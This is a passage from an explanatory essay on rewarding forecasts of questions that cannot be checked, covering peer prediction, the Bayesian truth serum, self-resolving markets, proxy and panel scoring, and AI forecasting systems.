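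Like reciprocal scoring, peer prediction has an uninformative equilibrium. If all the forecasters say "high" without doing any research, the organiser scores each of them as having given a 68% chance to something that was certain to happen:

| What the forecasters do | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.218 |
| One lies and the rest are honest | 0.347 |
| Everyone says "high" | 0.102 |
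| One says "low" and the rest say "high" | 0.462 |

The empty answer has less than half the loss of honesty, and it saves the forecasters the effort of research.

People do find such equilibria. In an experiment that Gao, Mao and two colleagues published in 2014, online workers played a simple peer prediction game for many rounds. Each received a private signal and was asked to report it, and the instructions listed the payment for every combination of reports. According to Lehmann, the players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while a control group on flat pay was more truthful. Coordination was unusually easy in this game, and honest reporting took the control group no extra effort. Flat pay may work less well when an honest answer takes a week of research.

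### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the organiser to know how common each answer should be. The organiser asks each person for their own answer and for their estimate of the share of people who will give each answer.

Let *x̄ₖ* be the share of people who actually give answer *k*, and let *ȳₖ* be the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. Someone who gives answer *k* and predicts shares *yⱼ* receives

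ln(*x̄ₖ*/*ȳₖ*) + α Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ*/*x̄ⱼ*),

where α is a positive number that the organiser chooses. The first term rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction of the shares and negative otherwise.

Suppose a large group of honest reviewers assesses the plant design. Those who answer "unsafe" predict that 38% of the group will give that answer, and the others predict 22%. If the design is unsafe, 80% will answer "unsafe", far more than anyone predicted, and each of them will earn 0.85 from the first term. If it is safe, only 20% will answer "unsafe", and each will lose 0.19. A reviewer who found a fault thinks there is a 31% chance that the design is unsafe, so she expects to score 0.13 by reporting the fault and −0.31 by answering "safe". She should report it even though she expects most of the group to disagree with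 her.

The reviewers must still start with the same beliefs about how common unsafe designs are. The group must also be large, and the answers must come from a fixed list. As with peer prediction, reviewers can coordinate on dishonest answers that pay at least as well as honest ones.

Zhou and colleagues used the serum in 2019 for long-term forecasts of energy prices. Lehmann points out that the scores made little sense. An expert who expected oil prices in Australia to rise by 11–25% would have earned a high score, as would one who expected a rise of 51% or more, but an expert who expected a rise in between would have earned a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the serum's assumptions didn't hold.

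Choice-matching, a later variation, uses a question that will resolve soon. In Lehmann's example, the organiser asks people what share of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. The organiser pays each person partly for her own accuracy about 2030 and partly for the accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic about fusion expects other sceptics to forecast the milestone best, so she expects to gain by giving the same answer about 2100 as they do.

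This works only if people with different views of the distant question also disagree about the near one. In a study in Warsaw, researchers paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their donations for planting trees. Only 54% of participants thought the two rose together, and up to 25% thought one fell as the other rose.

### Using many questions

If people answer many similar questions, the organiser can tell when their answers match only because they always say the same thing. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013. In a simple version, a forecaster gains a point if her answer matches a peer's answer to the same question and loses one if it matches the peer's answer to a different question.

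In the example with 80% accuracy, two honest forecasters agree on the same question 68% of the time. Their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so each can expect to score the difference, 0.18 points. If both always say "high", they match in both comparisons and score zero.

However, forecasters can still coordinate on an obvious feature that varies between questions. Suppose half of the questions mention war, and everyone answers "high" to those and "low" to the rest. Their answers will always match on the same question and will match half the time on different questions, so each forecaster earns 0.5 points, nearly three times the reward for honest research.

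Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, worked out how many questions two people must share for this kind of scheme to work. They required that scrambling one's answers could never raise the expected payment, and that unrelated answers would earn nothing on average. With three or fewer shared questions, the only rules that meet both conditions pay zero on average whatever people do. With four or five yes-or-no questions, exactly one rule works, apart from rescaled versions of it, and with six, other rules become possible. If the number of questions can vary at random, one rule needs fewer than three on average, although it sometimes needs many more.

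Yuqing Kong's rule, which works with four questions, uses the determinant of the table of joint answers. The determinant is *ad* − *bc*, where *a* is the chance that both people say "high", *d* is the chance that both say "low", and *b* and *c* are the chances of the two kinds of disagreement. It is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09 for the honest forecasters and zero if everyone always says "high".

To estimate the square of the determinant, the organiser divides the four questions into two pairs. If each forecaster says "high" to one question in a pair and "low" to the other, the pair scores 1 when their answers match and −1 when they don't. Otherwise, it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

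For honest forecasters, that product is 1 about 6% of the time, −1 about 2% of the time and 0 otherwise. Four questions are enough in theory, but few people would notice such a weak and noisy incentive. More questions reduce the noise, and Aznag and colleagues derived the least noisy version of the rule for any number of questions.

Finding enough suitable questions is harder when they concern the distant future. The proofs assume that the two people's evidence is related in the same way on every question. That may be roughly true of a thousand photographs, but it is implausible for questions about extinction from nuclear war, from an engineered pandemic and from AI. Scoring probabilities also takes more data than scoring yes-or-no answers. One family of rules in Lehmann's review needs about twice as many questions as there are possible answers, or about 20 if forecasters choose from ten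 probabilities.

### A market scored on its last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a self-resolving market that needs only one question. It works as follows:

1. The organiser posts a starting forecast.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and enters her own once.
3. After each forecast, the market ends with a small probability α.
4. The final few forecasters, *k* of them, receive a flat fee.
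5. The organiser pays everyone else for improving on the forecast before hers, and treats the last forecast as if it were the true probability.

If the last forecast is *r*, a forecaster who moved the market from *g*₀ to *g* receives

*r* ln(*g*/*g*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *g*)/(1 − *g*₀)).

Each forecaster earns the amount by which they reduce the market's cross-entropy, measured against the last forecast. Cross-entropy is the expected logarithmic loss of one forecast when another gives the true probabilities. A forecaster who raises the market from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the last forecast is 80%, and loses 0.10 if it is 30%.

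Because the market ends at random, no forecaster can know that hers will be the last forecast. An organiser who wants an average of 100 forecasters, with 90 paid by score and ten paid a flat fee, sets α at 1%.

The last forecast can stand in for the outcome because whoever makes it has seen all the earlier forecasts and has evidence of her own. If an honest forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance, and later forecasters will be honest and believe her, then 30% is also her best guess of the last forecast. New evidence may move it up or down, but she can't predict which.

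But later forecasters' trust also gives her a reason to lie. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50% and the first forecaster's evidence could lead her to either 49% or 99%. Only one forecaster follows her, and he knows almost nothing. Suppose her evidence leads her to 49%. If she reports 49%, he stays close to it, and her score under the plain cross-entropy rule is −0.693. If she reports 99% instead, he believes her, and her score is −0.055. She gains because the rule gives confident forecasts that agree a higher score than uncertain ones that agree.

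Scoring her only after several more people have forecast reduces this temptation. Suppose the event isn't going to happen, she has falsely said 99%, and ten more people then forecast, each with evidence that is right 80% of the time. If eight have evidence against the event and two have evidence for it, the forecast falls to about 2%, and she loses money by lying.

The number of later forecasters needed depends on how much they know. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between a forecaster's belief and the final forecast she should expect. To guarantee a gap below one percentage point, the market needs 21 later forecasters if their evidence is right 80% of the time, but 461 if it is right 55% of the time. These guarantees are conservative, but a gap of one point would still be too large to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

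The self-resolving market also has an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone repeats the same forecast. No one after the first forecaster then improves on the previous forecast, so those paid by score earn nothing. This is better than peer prediction, where forecasters earn more by giving an uninformative answer than by answering honestly.

Honest forecasters may still earn too little to cover the cost of their research, especially on small risks. Suppose the organiser pays $100 a point, and a forecaster can obtain evidence that is right 80% of the time. That evidence is worth about $19 to her if the market is at 50%, but only 82 cents if the market is at 1%.

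### Which assumptions fail for distant questions

Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that honesty is an equilibrium rests on five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- Before seeing their private evidence, all forecasters have the same beliefs about the question and about what evidence people might have, and they know this too.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what each person knew.
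- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence reveals nothing about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is conclusive.

Theorists make the first four assumptions about ordinary prediction markets too. But unlike a self-resolving market, an ordinary market eventually pays whoever was right, even if the other traders were irrational or badly informed.

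The second assumption is clearly false for questions about the distant future. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start with the same beliefs can't keep disagreeing once they know one another's conclusions. Yet the sceptics and the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI remained far apart after weeks of discussion. A forecaster in a self-resolving market would have to guess which camp the last forecaster will belong to.

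The fourth assumption fails because people read the same reports. Suppose five forecasters all rely on one report that has an 80% chance of being right. That report justifies moving the market from 50% to 80%. If each forecaster assumes that the others have separate evidence, they will together move it to 99.9%.

Some long-range questions also violate the fifth assumption, because most people have no information to add. The market then pays people for predicting the opinion of the last forecaster, who is no better informed than the first.

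*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example in which the third assumption, that a forecast reveals the evidence behind it, fails. A hypothesis and two alternatives are equally likely at first. One expert has ruled out the first alternative and another has ruled out the second, so each gives the hypothesis a 50% chance. Their combined evidence proves the hypothesis, but if they exchange only probabilities and each assumes that the other has the same evidence, both will stay at 50%.

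Osipov and Osipov propose adding a chat to a self-resolving play-money market. At the end, the organiser makes a random draw in which "yes" wins with a probability equal to the final price. Participants can receive real rewards in proportion to their winnings. Osipov and Osipov argue that it is easy to get people to share their evidence in the chat and to trade as if the truth would decide the result.

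They cite an experiment in which traders had to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. When traders could learn from one another only through prices, they failed to combine their information in half of the cases. When all the information was public, they always succeeded. This is good evidence that sharing reasons helps, but the researchers published the information themselves, whereas a trader who has bet on "yes" has reason to post the evidence for it and keep quiet about the evidence against.

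### Manipulation

In a market that pays the closing price, somebody with an outside motive can push the price wherever he likes. Other traders have no reliable reward for pushing it back, because no outcome will prove him wrong. The blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024) describes Srinivasan and colleagues' design as an important improvement. If *M* of *N* forecasters are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the last forecast is *M*/*N*, so attracting many honest forecasters makes manipulation expensive.

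This defence is weaker for small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that a risk is 1%, and she knows that one participant in 100 will enter 99% regardless of the evidence. Even if honest forecasters ignore the manipulator, the last forecast will on average be

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% ≈ 2%.

Her best report is the average she expects, so a 1% chance of manipulation doubles it.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts to make payments less erratic. This doesn't remove the bias, because the average still includes the manipulator's forecasts at the same rate. They also suggest placing trusted forecasters at the end if the organiser has enough of them. That would solve the problem, but an organiser who knows whom to trust could just ask those people for their forecasts.

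Bayesian Investor also doubts that participants will be honest if they are certain no outcome will ever settle the question, and thinks honesty is more plausible if there is even a small chance that one will. The blogger thinks self-resolving markets are most useful for questions on which evidence gradually accumulates, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In 2020, a market could have rewarded people for anticipating what better-informed forecasters would think years later. A market on whether AI will destroy humanity could work the same way if warning signs appear first, but it would be biased against scenarios in which disaster comes before anyone learns anything new.

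### Urns in the laboratory

People might treat a self-resolving market as what the economist John Maynard Keynes called a beauty contest, in which everyone tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) proposes a more hopeful "face value" hypothesis, that traders will try to answer the question because they need something to coordinate on and the question is the only thing they all have in front of them.

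Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested this with six people, who estimated the share of black balls in an urn. In each of ten rounds, they randomly assigned three of them to an ordinary market and the other three to a self-resolving one. Both groups saw the same five draws from the urn, one at a time. The ordinary market paid according to the true share, and the self-resolving market paid according to its own closing price. Each market closed at a random moment.

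The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.012 against 0.033. One round accounts for most of the difference. The urn in round nine had 28% black balls, and the self-resolving market closed at 24% while the ordinary one closed at 72%. Since 72% was the share of white balls, somebody may have mixed up the colours. Leaving out that round makes the two kinds of market almost equal:

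| Average squared error | Ordinary markets | Self-resolving markets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Without round nine | 0.014 | 0.013 |

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the study was too small to detect a real difference between the markets. The instructions described the closing price as the market's judgment in light of the draws, which may also have encouraged people to take the question at face value. In interviews two days later, four of the six participants could clearly explain how the payments differed. One of those four said it just wasn't clear what else to do but use the draws and assume everyone else was doing so.

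*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), a follow-up study, again found the two kinds of market practically equivalent in accuracy. Lehmann is cautious about this result because very few of the participants, recruited online, passed a test on the rules. People who don't know they are in a self-resolving market will naturally trade as they would in an ordinary one.

An earlier experiment, *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012), compared an ordinary market with three that paid according to their own prices. Lehmann reports that the three did slightly worse. But the experiment had only 78 participants, and none of the three did better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little knowledge to combine.

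Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design, which pays the final forecasters a flat fee, but none of these experiments tested it. The urn experiments also came close to meeting the assumptions that fail for distant questions. Every participant received some evidence, all of it was equally reliable, and everyone could easily understand what it meant. The studies show that people with good evidence will often use it even when nobody will check the answer, but not what people will do when the evidence is poor and they expect others to disagree, or when somebody is trying to manipulate the price.

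### Rules that participants can't follow

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that he couldn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He found the evidence for them sparse and weak, mainly because the rules are complicated. If participants don't understand how their answers affect their pay, the payment rule can't influence what they say, and an experiment can't test it.

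In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain how it works, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. This often works. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who were asked hypothetically said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, while people who had to pay gave 44%. When the researchers asked a third group the hypothetical question but told them that truthful answers would earn more, the figure was 47%.

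But such experiments test the effect of claiming that honesty earns the most, and participants would behave the same way if the researchers paid them at random. The claim may also be false, because it holds only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions are met. Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment without the claim, in which participants only watched their scores change, and their answers became more accurate as the survey went on. This is some evidence that the serum itself works.

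Lehmann thinks more highly of an experiment on peer betting, in which people in effect bet on how many others will give a certain answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments in full and didn't hint that honesty was best. Participants had to identify the right box out of two, and could do a tedious task to see a marble drawn from it. Those in the peer betting group did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people paid for choosing the right box. The extra effort made their answers more accurate. Another study of a very similar mechanism found no improvement over flat pay.

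Simpler rules may have better prospects. Atanasov and colleagues tested one on low-probability events in 2025, scoring each person against a combination of everybody's forecasts. It improved accuracy over simply asking people by about as much as the Brier score did. This is encouraging for questions about rare catastrophes, although forecasters who share the same mistake would still earn good scores.

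Lehmann argues that researchers should compare these mechanisms with asking people for their honest opinion and paying a flat fee, because that is the usual alternative when nobody can check the answer. Flat pay often does reasonably well, and a complicated reward can confuse people or encourage them to collude. There is hardly any direct evidence either way for long-range forecasts. Mandal and colleagues tried to test peer prediction for this purpose in 2020, but all of their groups forecast worse than random guessing. As a first step, Lehmann suggests opening self-resolving markets on existing play-money sites, where experienced traders could try to exploit these markets.

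## Expert consensus as a stand-in for the answer

When nobody can observe an outcome, an organiser can treat expert opinion as the answer. There are three main ways to do this:

- A panel or a named person rules on the question, and the organiser scores forecasts against the ruling.
- The organiser scores each forecast against a combination of other people's forecasts, a practice known as proxy scoring.
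- Experts study the question after the forecasts are in, and the organiser scores the forecasts against what the experts conclude.

These methods all reward forecasters for predicting an opinion, so a forecaster does best by reporting her own estimate only if she expects that opinion to match it on average.

### The cost of disagreeing with a panel

Suppose a panel will rule on whether a solvent caused a cluster of cancers in a factory town. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it did, but only a 10% chance that the panel will say so. If she reports 60%, her expected Brier score against the ruling is 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.34. If she reports 10%, it is 0.09, which is better because lower scores are better. The difference of 0.25 is the square of the gap between her belief and her forecast of the ruling. It is the same if the panel will instead state a probability and she expects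 it to be 10%. If she loses $100 for each point, reporting her own belief costs her $25 more on average.

A forecaster scored against an expert panel's conclusion expects honesty to lower her score only if she thinks the panel will overlook or misjudge something. If she expected the panel to know everything she knows, and more, her own estimate would be her best guess of its conclusion. Some forecasters who believe they know better than the panel are cranks and others have read the one study that matters, and the organiser can't use the scores to tell which are which.

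An organiser who knows how often a panel errs can correct for it. Suppose a panel gives the wrong ruling in 20% of cases, whichever answer is true. Let *S*₁ be the Brier score a forecast would earn if the true answer were "yes", and *S*₀ the score if it were "no". The organiser gives the forecaster

(0.8*S*₁ − 0.2*S*₀) / 0.6 if the panel says "yes", and (0.8*S*₀ − 0.2*S*₁) / 0.6 if it says "no".

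A forecast of 90% scores −0.26 if the panel says "yes" and 1.08 if it says "no". If the true answer is "yes", the panel says "yes" 80% of the time, so the forecaster's average score is 0.01, the same as if she had been scored against the true answer.

However, the correction works only if the forecaster agrees with the organiser about the panel's error rates. If the rate is 20% in each direction, someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the true answer about the solvent is "yes" should expect a "yes" ruling with 56% probability. The forecaster in the example puts that probability at 10%, because she thinks the panel is wrong about this solvent in particular. The correction makes her incentives worse, lowering her best report from 10% to zero.

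Researchers have used surrogate scoring, a method with a similar aim, to pay forecasters early. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, participants judged claims in batches of ten, and the organisers estimated each person's accuracy from their peers' predictions. The top four in each batch won $80, $40, $20 and $20 without having to wait for a replication. Lehmann objects to fixed prizes for the top-ranked people in such studies because competing for a rank changes the incentives the scoring rule was meant to create.

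He also describes an unplanned case in which a crowd's opinion settled its own bets. Psychologists had traded on whether the findings in a large replication project, Many Labs 2, would hold up. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market at its final prices, and no participant objected. When the results arrived, the market had favoured the right answer 75% of the time. For the other 25% of findings, the organisers had paid traders who correctly bet against the crowd as if they were wrong. Since the traders had expected the replication results to settle their bets, the episode can't show how people trade when they know that the crowd's opinion will do so.

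### Scoring against the crowd

Proxy scoring can be useful even when the outcome will arrive fairly soon. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an American presidential election. All 50 states vote on the same day, so there are no early results to help decide whose forecasts deserve more weight. An intelligence agency trying to hire good forecasters has a similar problem, because it can't wait for enough questions to resolve.

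Their rule replaces the outcome in the Brier score with a proxy. If *y* is the forecast and *θ̂* the proxy, the score is

1 − (*y* − *θ̂*)²,

where higher is better. They prove that the rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, which means that its average equals the true probability. It can be wrong every time. If an event has a 70% chance, a proxy that is equally likely to be 50% or 90% is good enough. What affects her report, though, is whether the forecaster believes the proxy is unbiased.

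Witkowski and colleagues used an extremized mean as their proxy. If *m* is the average forecast, the proxy is

*m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²).

This pushes an average of 70% up to 84%. The adjustment often improves accuracy because people who each hold part of the evidence tend to be too cautious, which makes their average too cautious as well. But the same formula turns 1% into 0.01%. A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and expects everyone else to say so too, would do best by reporting 0.01%. The exponent of 2 came from earlier geopolitical forecasts, which are a poor guide to how much to adjust an estimate of extinction risk.

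The test of proxy scores used forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions from one year of the Good Judgment Project. Proxy scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes, and the comparison was most favorable when there were few questions. This is a substantial advantage because, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, it takes roughly 100 questions to tell skill from luck using outcomes.

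Later work mostly supports this. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, scored AI models against a combination of other models' forecasts. The proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores and fluctuated less over time. But the choice of proxy mattered a great deal. Simple means and medians could perform poorly, while averaging the log odds and then extremizing worked consistently well.

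These results are about picking good forecasters, which is easier than motivating them. The Good Judgment forecasters expected the project to score them on outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what the crowd would say. Lehmann calls it "a fruitless exercise" to test a payment rule on data from people working under a different one. As a more direct test, he suggests offering people a fair bet on the outcome after they have given a forecast for a proxy score. If someone's bet contradicts their forecast, the forecast was probably not honest.

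Another approach, full accuracy scoring, uses outcomes for resolved questions and proxy scores for open ones. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock found in 2023 that this identified skilled forecasters better than past results alone. The proxy scores predicted accuracy extremely well in one of their two datasets and barely at all in the other, and Lehmann notes that the paper doesn't explain why.

Paying for both agreement and accuracy reduces the incentive to conform, but not by much if the outcome is far away. If a share λ of the reward depends on the outcome and the rest on the crowd, a forecaster who believes *p* and expects the crowd to say *c* should report λ*p* + (1 − λ)*c*. If the two payments are equal in dollars, but the outcome is 50 years away and she discounts at 5% a year, λ is only about 0.08. If she believes 60% and expects the crowd to say 10%, her best report is then 14%.

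### Why rare events are a tempting case

Proxy scoring is more useful for forecasts of unlikely events, because outcomes provide very little information about how good those forecasts are. Suppose some events each have a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%. The first has the better expected Brier score, but only by 0.0016 per question, and a single event can cancel the small gains from many questions. It takes about 100 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. If the proxy is exactly 1%, the first forecaster scores better by 0.0016 on the first question.

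But if the crowd's average is above 3%, the forecaster who says 5% is closer to it and gets the better score every time. Proxy scoring removes luck but not the crowd's bias, and asking more questions won't help if the bias is the same on all of them.

In the 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues, proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. The experiment is better evidence about incentives than a reanalysis of old forecasts, because it measured how people's judgments changed under different scoring rules. It doesn't show how people would behave if they thought the crowd was badly wrong about a risk nobody has experienced.

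Court and colleagues (2018) got less encouraging results in an experiment on Australian box-office revenues. They paid people more for estimates closer to the median, and the participants beat random guessing. But the same people were much more accurate on other questions where the researchers scored them against real revenues. Those questions may just have been easier, and Lehmann found it unclear how much the participants knew about the payment rule.

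### When an average is a good target

An average of expert estimates is a good target if the experts' errors are independent. Suppose 100 experts each estimate a probability and are typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average will typically be wrong by only two points. But if half of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, the typical error of the average rises to about 14 points, and adding a million more experts would hardly reduce it.

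Experts share mistakes because they read the same papers and trained in the same places. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes this dependence as one of the biggest challenges in combining judgments. It also describes research in which competition improved the combined forecast. Experts trying to beat one another emphasised what only they knew, so their forecasts became less alike. Proxy scoring encourages experts to make their forecasts more alike, because it rewards them for using private information only to the extent that it helps predict what the rest of the crowd will say.

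An organiser can try to correct for shared information by asking each person what the others will say. Suppose the average forecast is 30%, but people expected the average to be 25%. Their private evidence seems to support a higher figure, so the organiser moves her estimate above 30%. When Palley and Soll tested this in 2019, it produced small but significant gains for estimates of a coin's bias, in a setting built to match the theory, and smaller gains for grocery prices. For college basketball games, it reduced the error by only about 1%.

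The panel should also know more than the person it is scoring. Suppose a junior geologist has examined one rock sample, and a panel will see that sample and 40 others. She can't tell whether the others would raise or lower her estimate, so her best guess of the panel's estimate is her own. If the panel will not see her sample, her best report lies between her own estimate and what she would have said without the sample, because the sample helps her predict what the other 40 will show but won't itself count towards the panel's estimate. Karger and colleagues' experiment on reciprocal scoring resembled the first case, which is the favourable one, because ordinary participants were predicting a much more accurate panel. When leading experts judge one another, none of them is scored by a panel that has all their evidence and more.

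### A consensus of 5%

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, and AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

Three imaginary forecasters show what proxy scoring would have done if the organiser had paid them that summer. Lower scores are better:

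| Forecast | Score against the 5% consensus | Score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Proxy scoring puts the forecasters in exactly the wrong order. An extremized proxy would have penalized the dissenters even more, because extremizing turns an average of 5% into about 0.3%.

One surprise doesn't prove that the consensus was unreasonable, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But it is evidence in favour of someone who said 60% over someone who said 5%, because the event was 12 times as likely under the first forecast. We need to check the consensus's other forecasts to judge whether it was unlucky or biased.

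### Were the errors shared?

Superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found when he reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Todd, who writes about AI and had taken part in an expert forecasting panel himself, included his own mistakes:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
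|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

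The errors look shared rather than independent. Experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more, so an average of the three groups' forecasts would also have been too slow. Surveying more people didn't help either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

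Forecasters probably made fewer separate mistakes than the table suggests. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. His own forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. If many people made the same compromise, one wrong assumption would account for most of the misses. The record would then be weaker evidence that forecasters are always too cautious about AI, but stronger evidence against using their average as the answer, since averaging can't remove an assumption everyone shares.

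The crowd was right about some things. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't accept that AI is unusually hard to forecast. But superforecasters and experts had also underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation for the later misses.

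### Whose consensus?

An organiser who wants to score forecasts of an AI catastrophe has to choose among groups that disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives figures from an expert panel that answered in May and June 2026. The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. (An ensemble of AI models gave 12.3% by 2100.)

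In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, and the median expert put it at 12%. The 2026 panel's answer to a similar question was 5%, but the panel consisted of different people. The drop from 12% may therefore only reflect which experts the organiser invited, and it doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

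The public's estimate depends heavily on how the question is asked. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results discussed a survey that asked for odds and gave examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer for human extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 1 in 30 million. One reader suspected that such examples lower people's answers and that asking for percentages raises them, and wanted to see experts tested the same way. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.

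The organiser's choice of panel largely determines the answer. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% should report 2% if the target is the view of the 2022 superforecasters, and 12% if it is the view of the 2022 experts.

She could choose the group with the best record. In Todd's review, the leaders of AI companies came closest on the pace of progress and were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18. Relying on them would be awkward, though, because they have a financial interest in what people believe about AI, and being right about how fast it improves doesn't make them right about whether it will kill people.

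### Forecasting what experts will conclude later

A panel is a better target if it will know more by the time it answers. Suppose the panel on the solvent now thinks there is a 10% chance that it caused the cancers, and will spend a year on the question. Let *s* be the chance that the year's work reveals the true answer. If it doesn't, the panel will stay at 10%. A forecaster who believes 60% expects the panel's eventual figure to average 0.6*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*):

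| Chance that study reveals the answer | Best report | Extra cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.0625 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 60% | 0 |

The penalty for dissent falls quickly because it depends on the square of the gap. If further study has an 80% chance of settling the question, a dissenter's penalty is only 4% of what it would be if the panel answered today. She also has a reason to look for evidence that the panel will find later, which is work an organiser wants to pay for. Having the panel judge later is therefore the most promising way to use experts as a stand-in for the answer.

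Studying every question for a year would be expensive, so the organiser can collect forecasts on 100 questions, choose five at random for study and multiply the payments on those five by 20. She should hide the forecasts from the panel until it has finished, or the panel may adopt them. She also needs experts who will admit they were wrong. If the panel has publicly defended the solvent for years, *s* measures the chance that evidence will change the experts' minds, which may be much lower than the chance that they will find that evidence.

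Trials of this approach are scarce. In one small experiment, forecasters predicted what a researcher would conclude after looking into a set of claims. The organisers largely trusted the participants and expected fake accounts to become a problem if they opened the scheme to everyone. A stronger test would use questions that resolve within two years. Researchers could have a panel study each question for a month, pay one randomly chosen group of forecasters for predicting the panel's conclusion and another for predicting the outcome, and compare both groups' forecasts with what happened.

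The approach suits questions on which evidence exists but is hard to gather, such as the cause of a past epidemic or whether a published finding will replicate. It is less useful when further study changes few minds. The sceptics and worriers who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 changed their estimates little, so each group's first estimate would have been a good prediction of its final one.

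## AI systems on questions without an answer key

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within weeks or months. They are also fast and cheap, so people have begun to ask them about outcomes that nobody can check for decades. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch for the probability that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question.

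The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may share a mistake, and waiting until 2040 may not reveal it. According to FutureSearch's answer, the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to show whether the rate has halved.

### Learning from resolved questions

Most AI forecasters are general language models inside a program that guides their research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one of the strongest, from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning before producing the final probability.

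Developers can also train a model on questions whose answers they know. The blogger accelxr writes in *Automated Oracle* that the passage of time supplies such answers free and in large numbers. Suppose developers ask a model the same question three times and get 20%, 40% and 70%. If the event happened, the Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.09, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did for the third answer. The 70% may have been a lucky guess, but over thousands of questions a proper score favours honest, well-informed probabilities.

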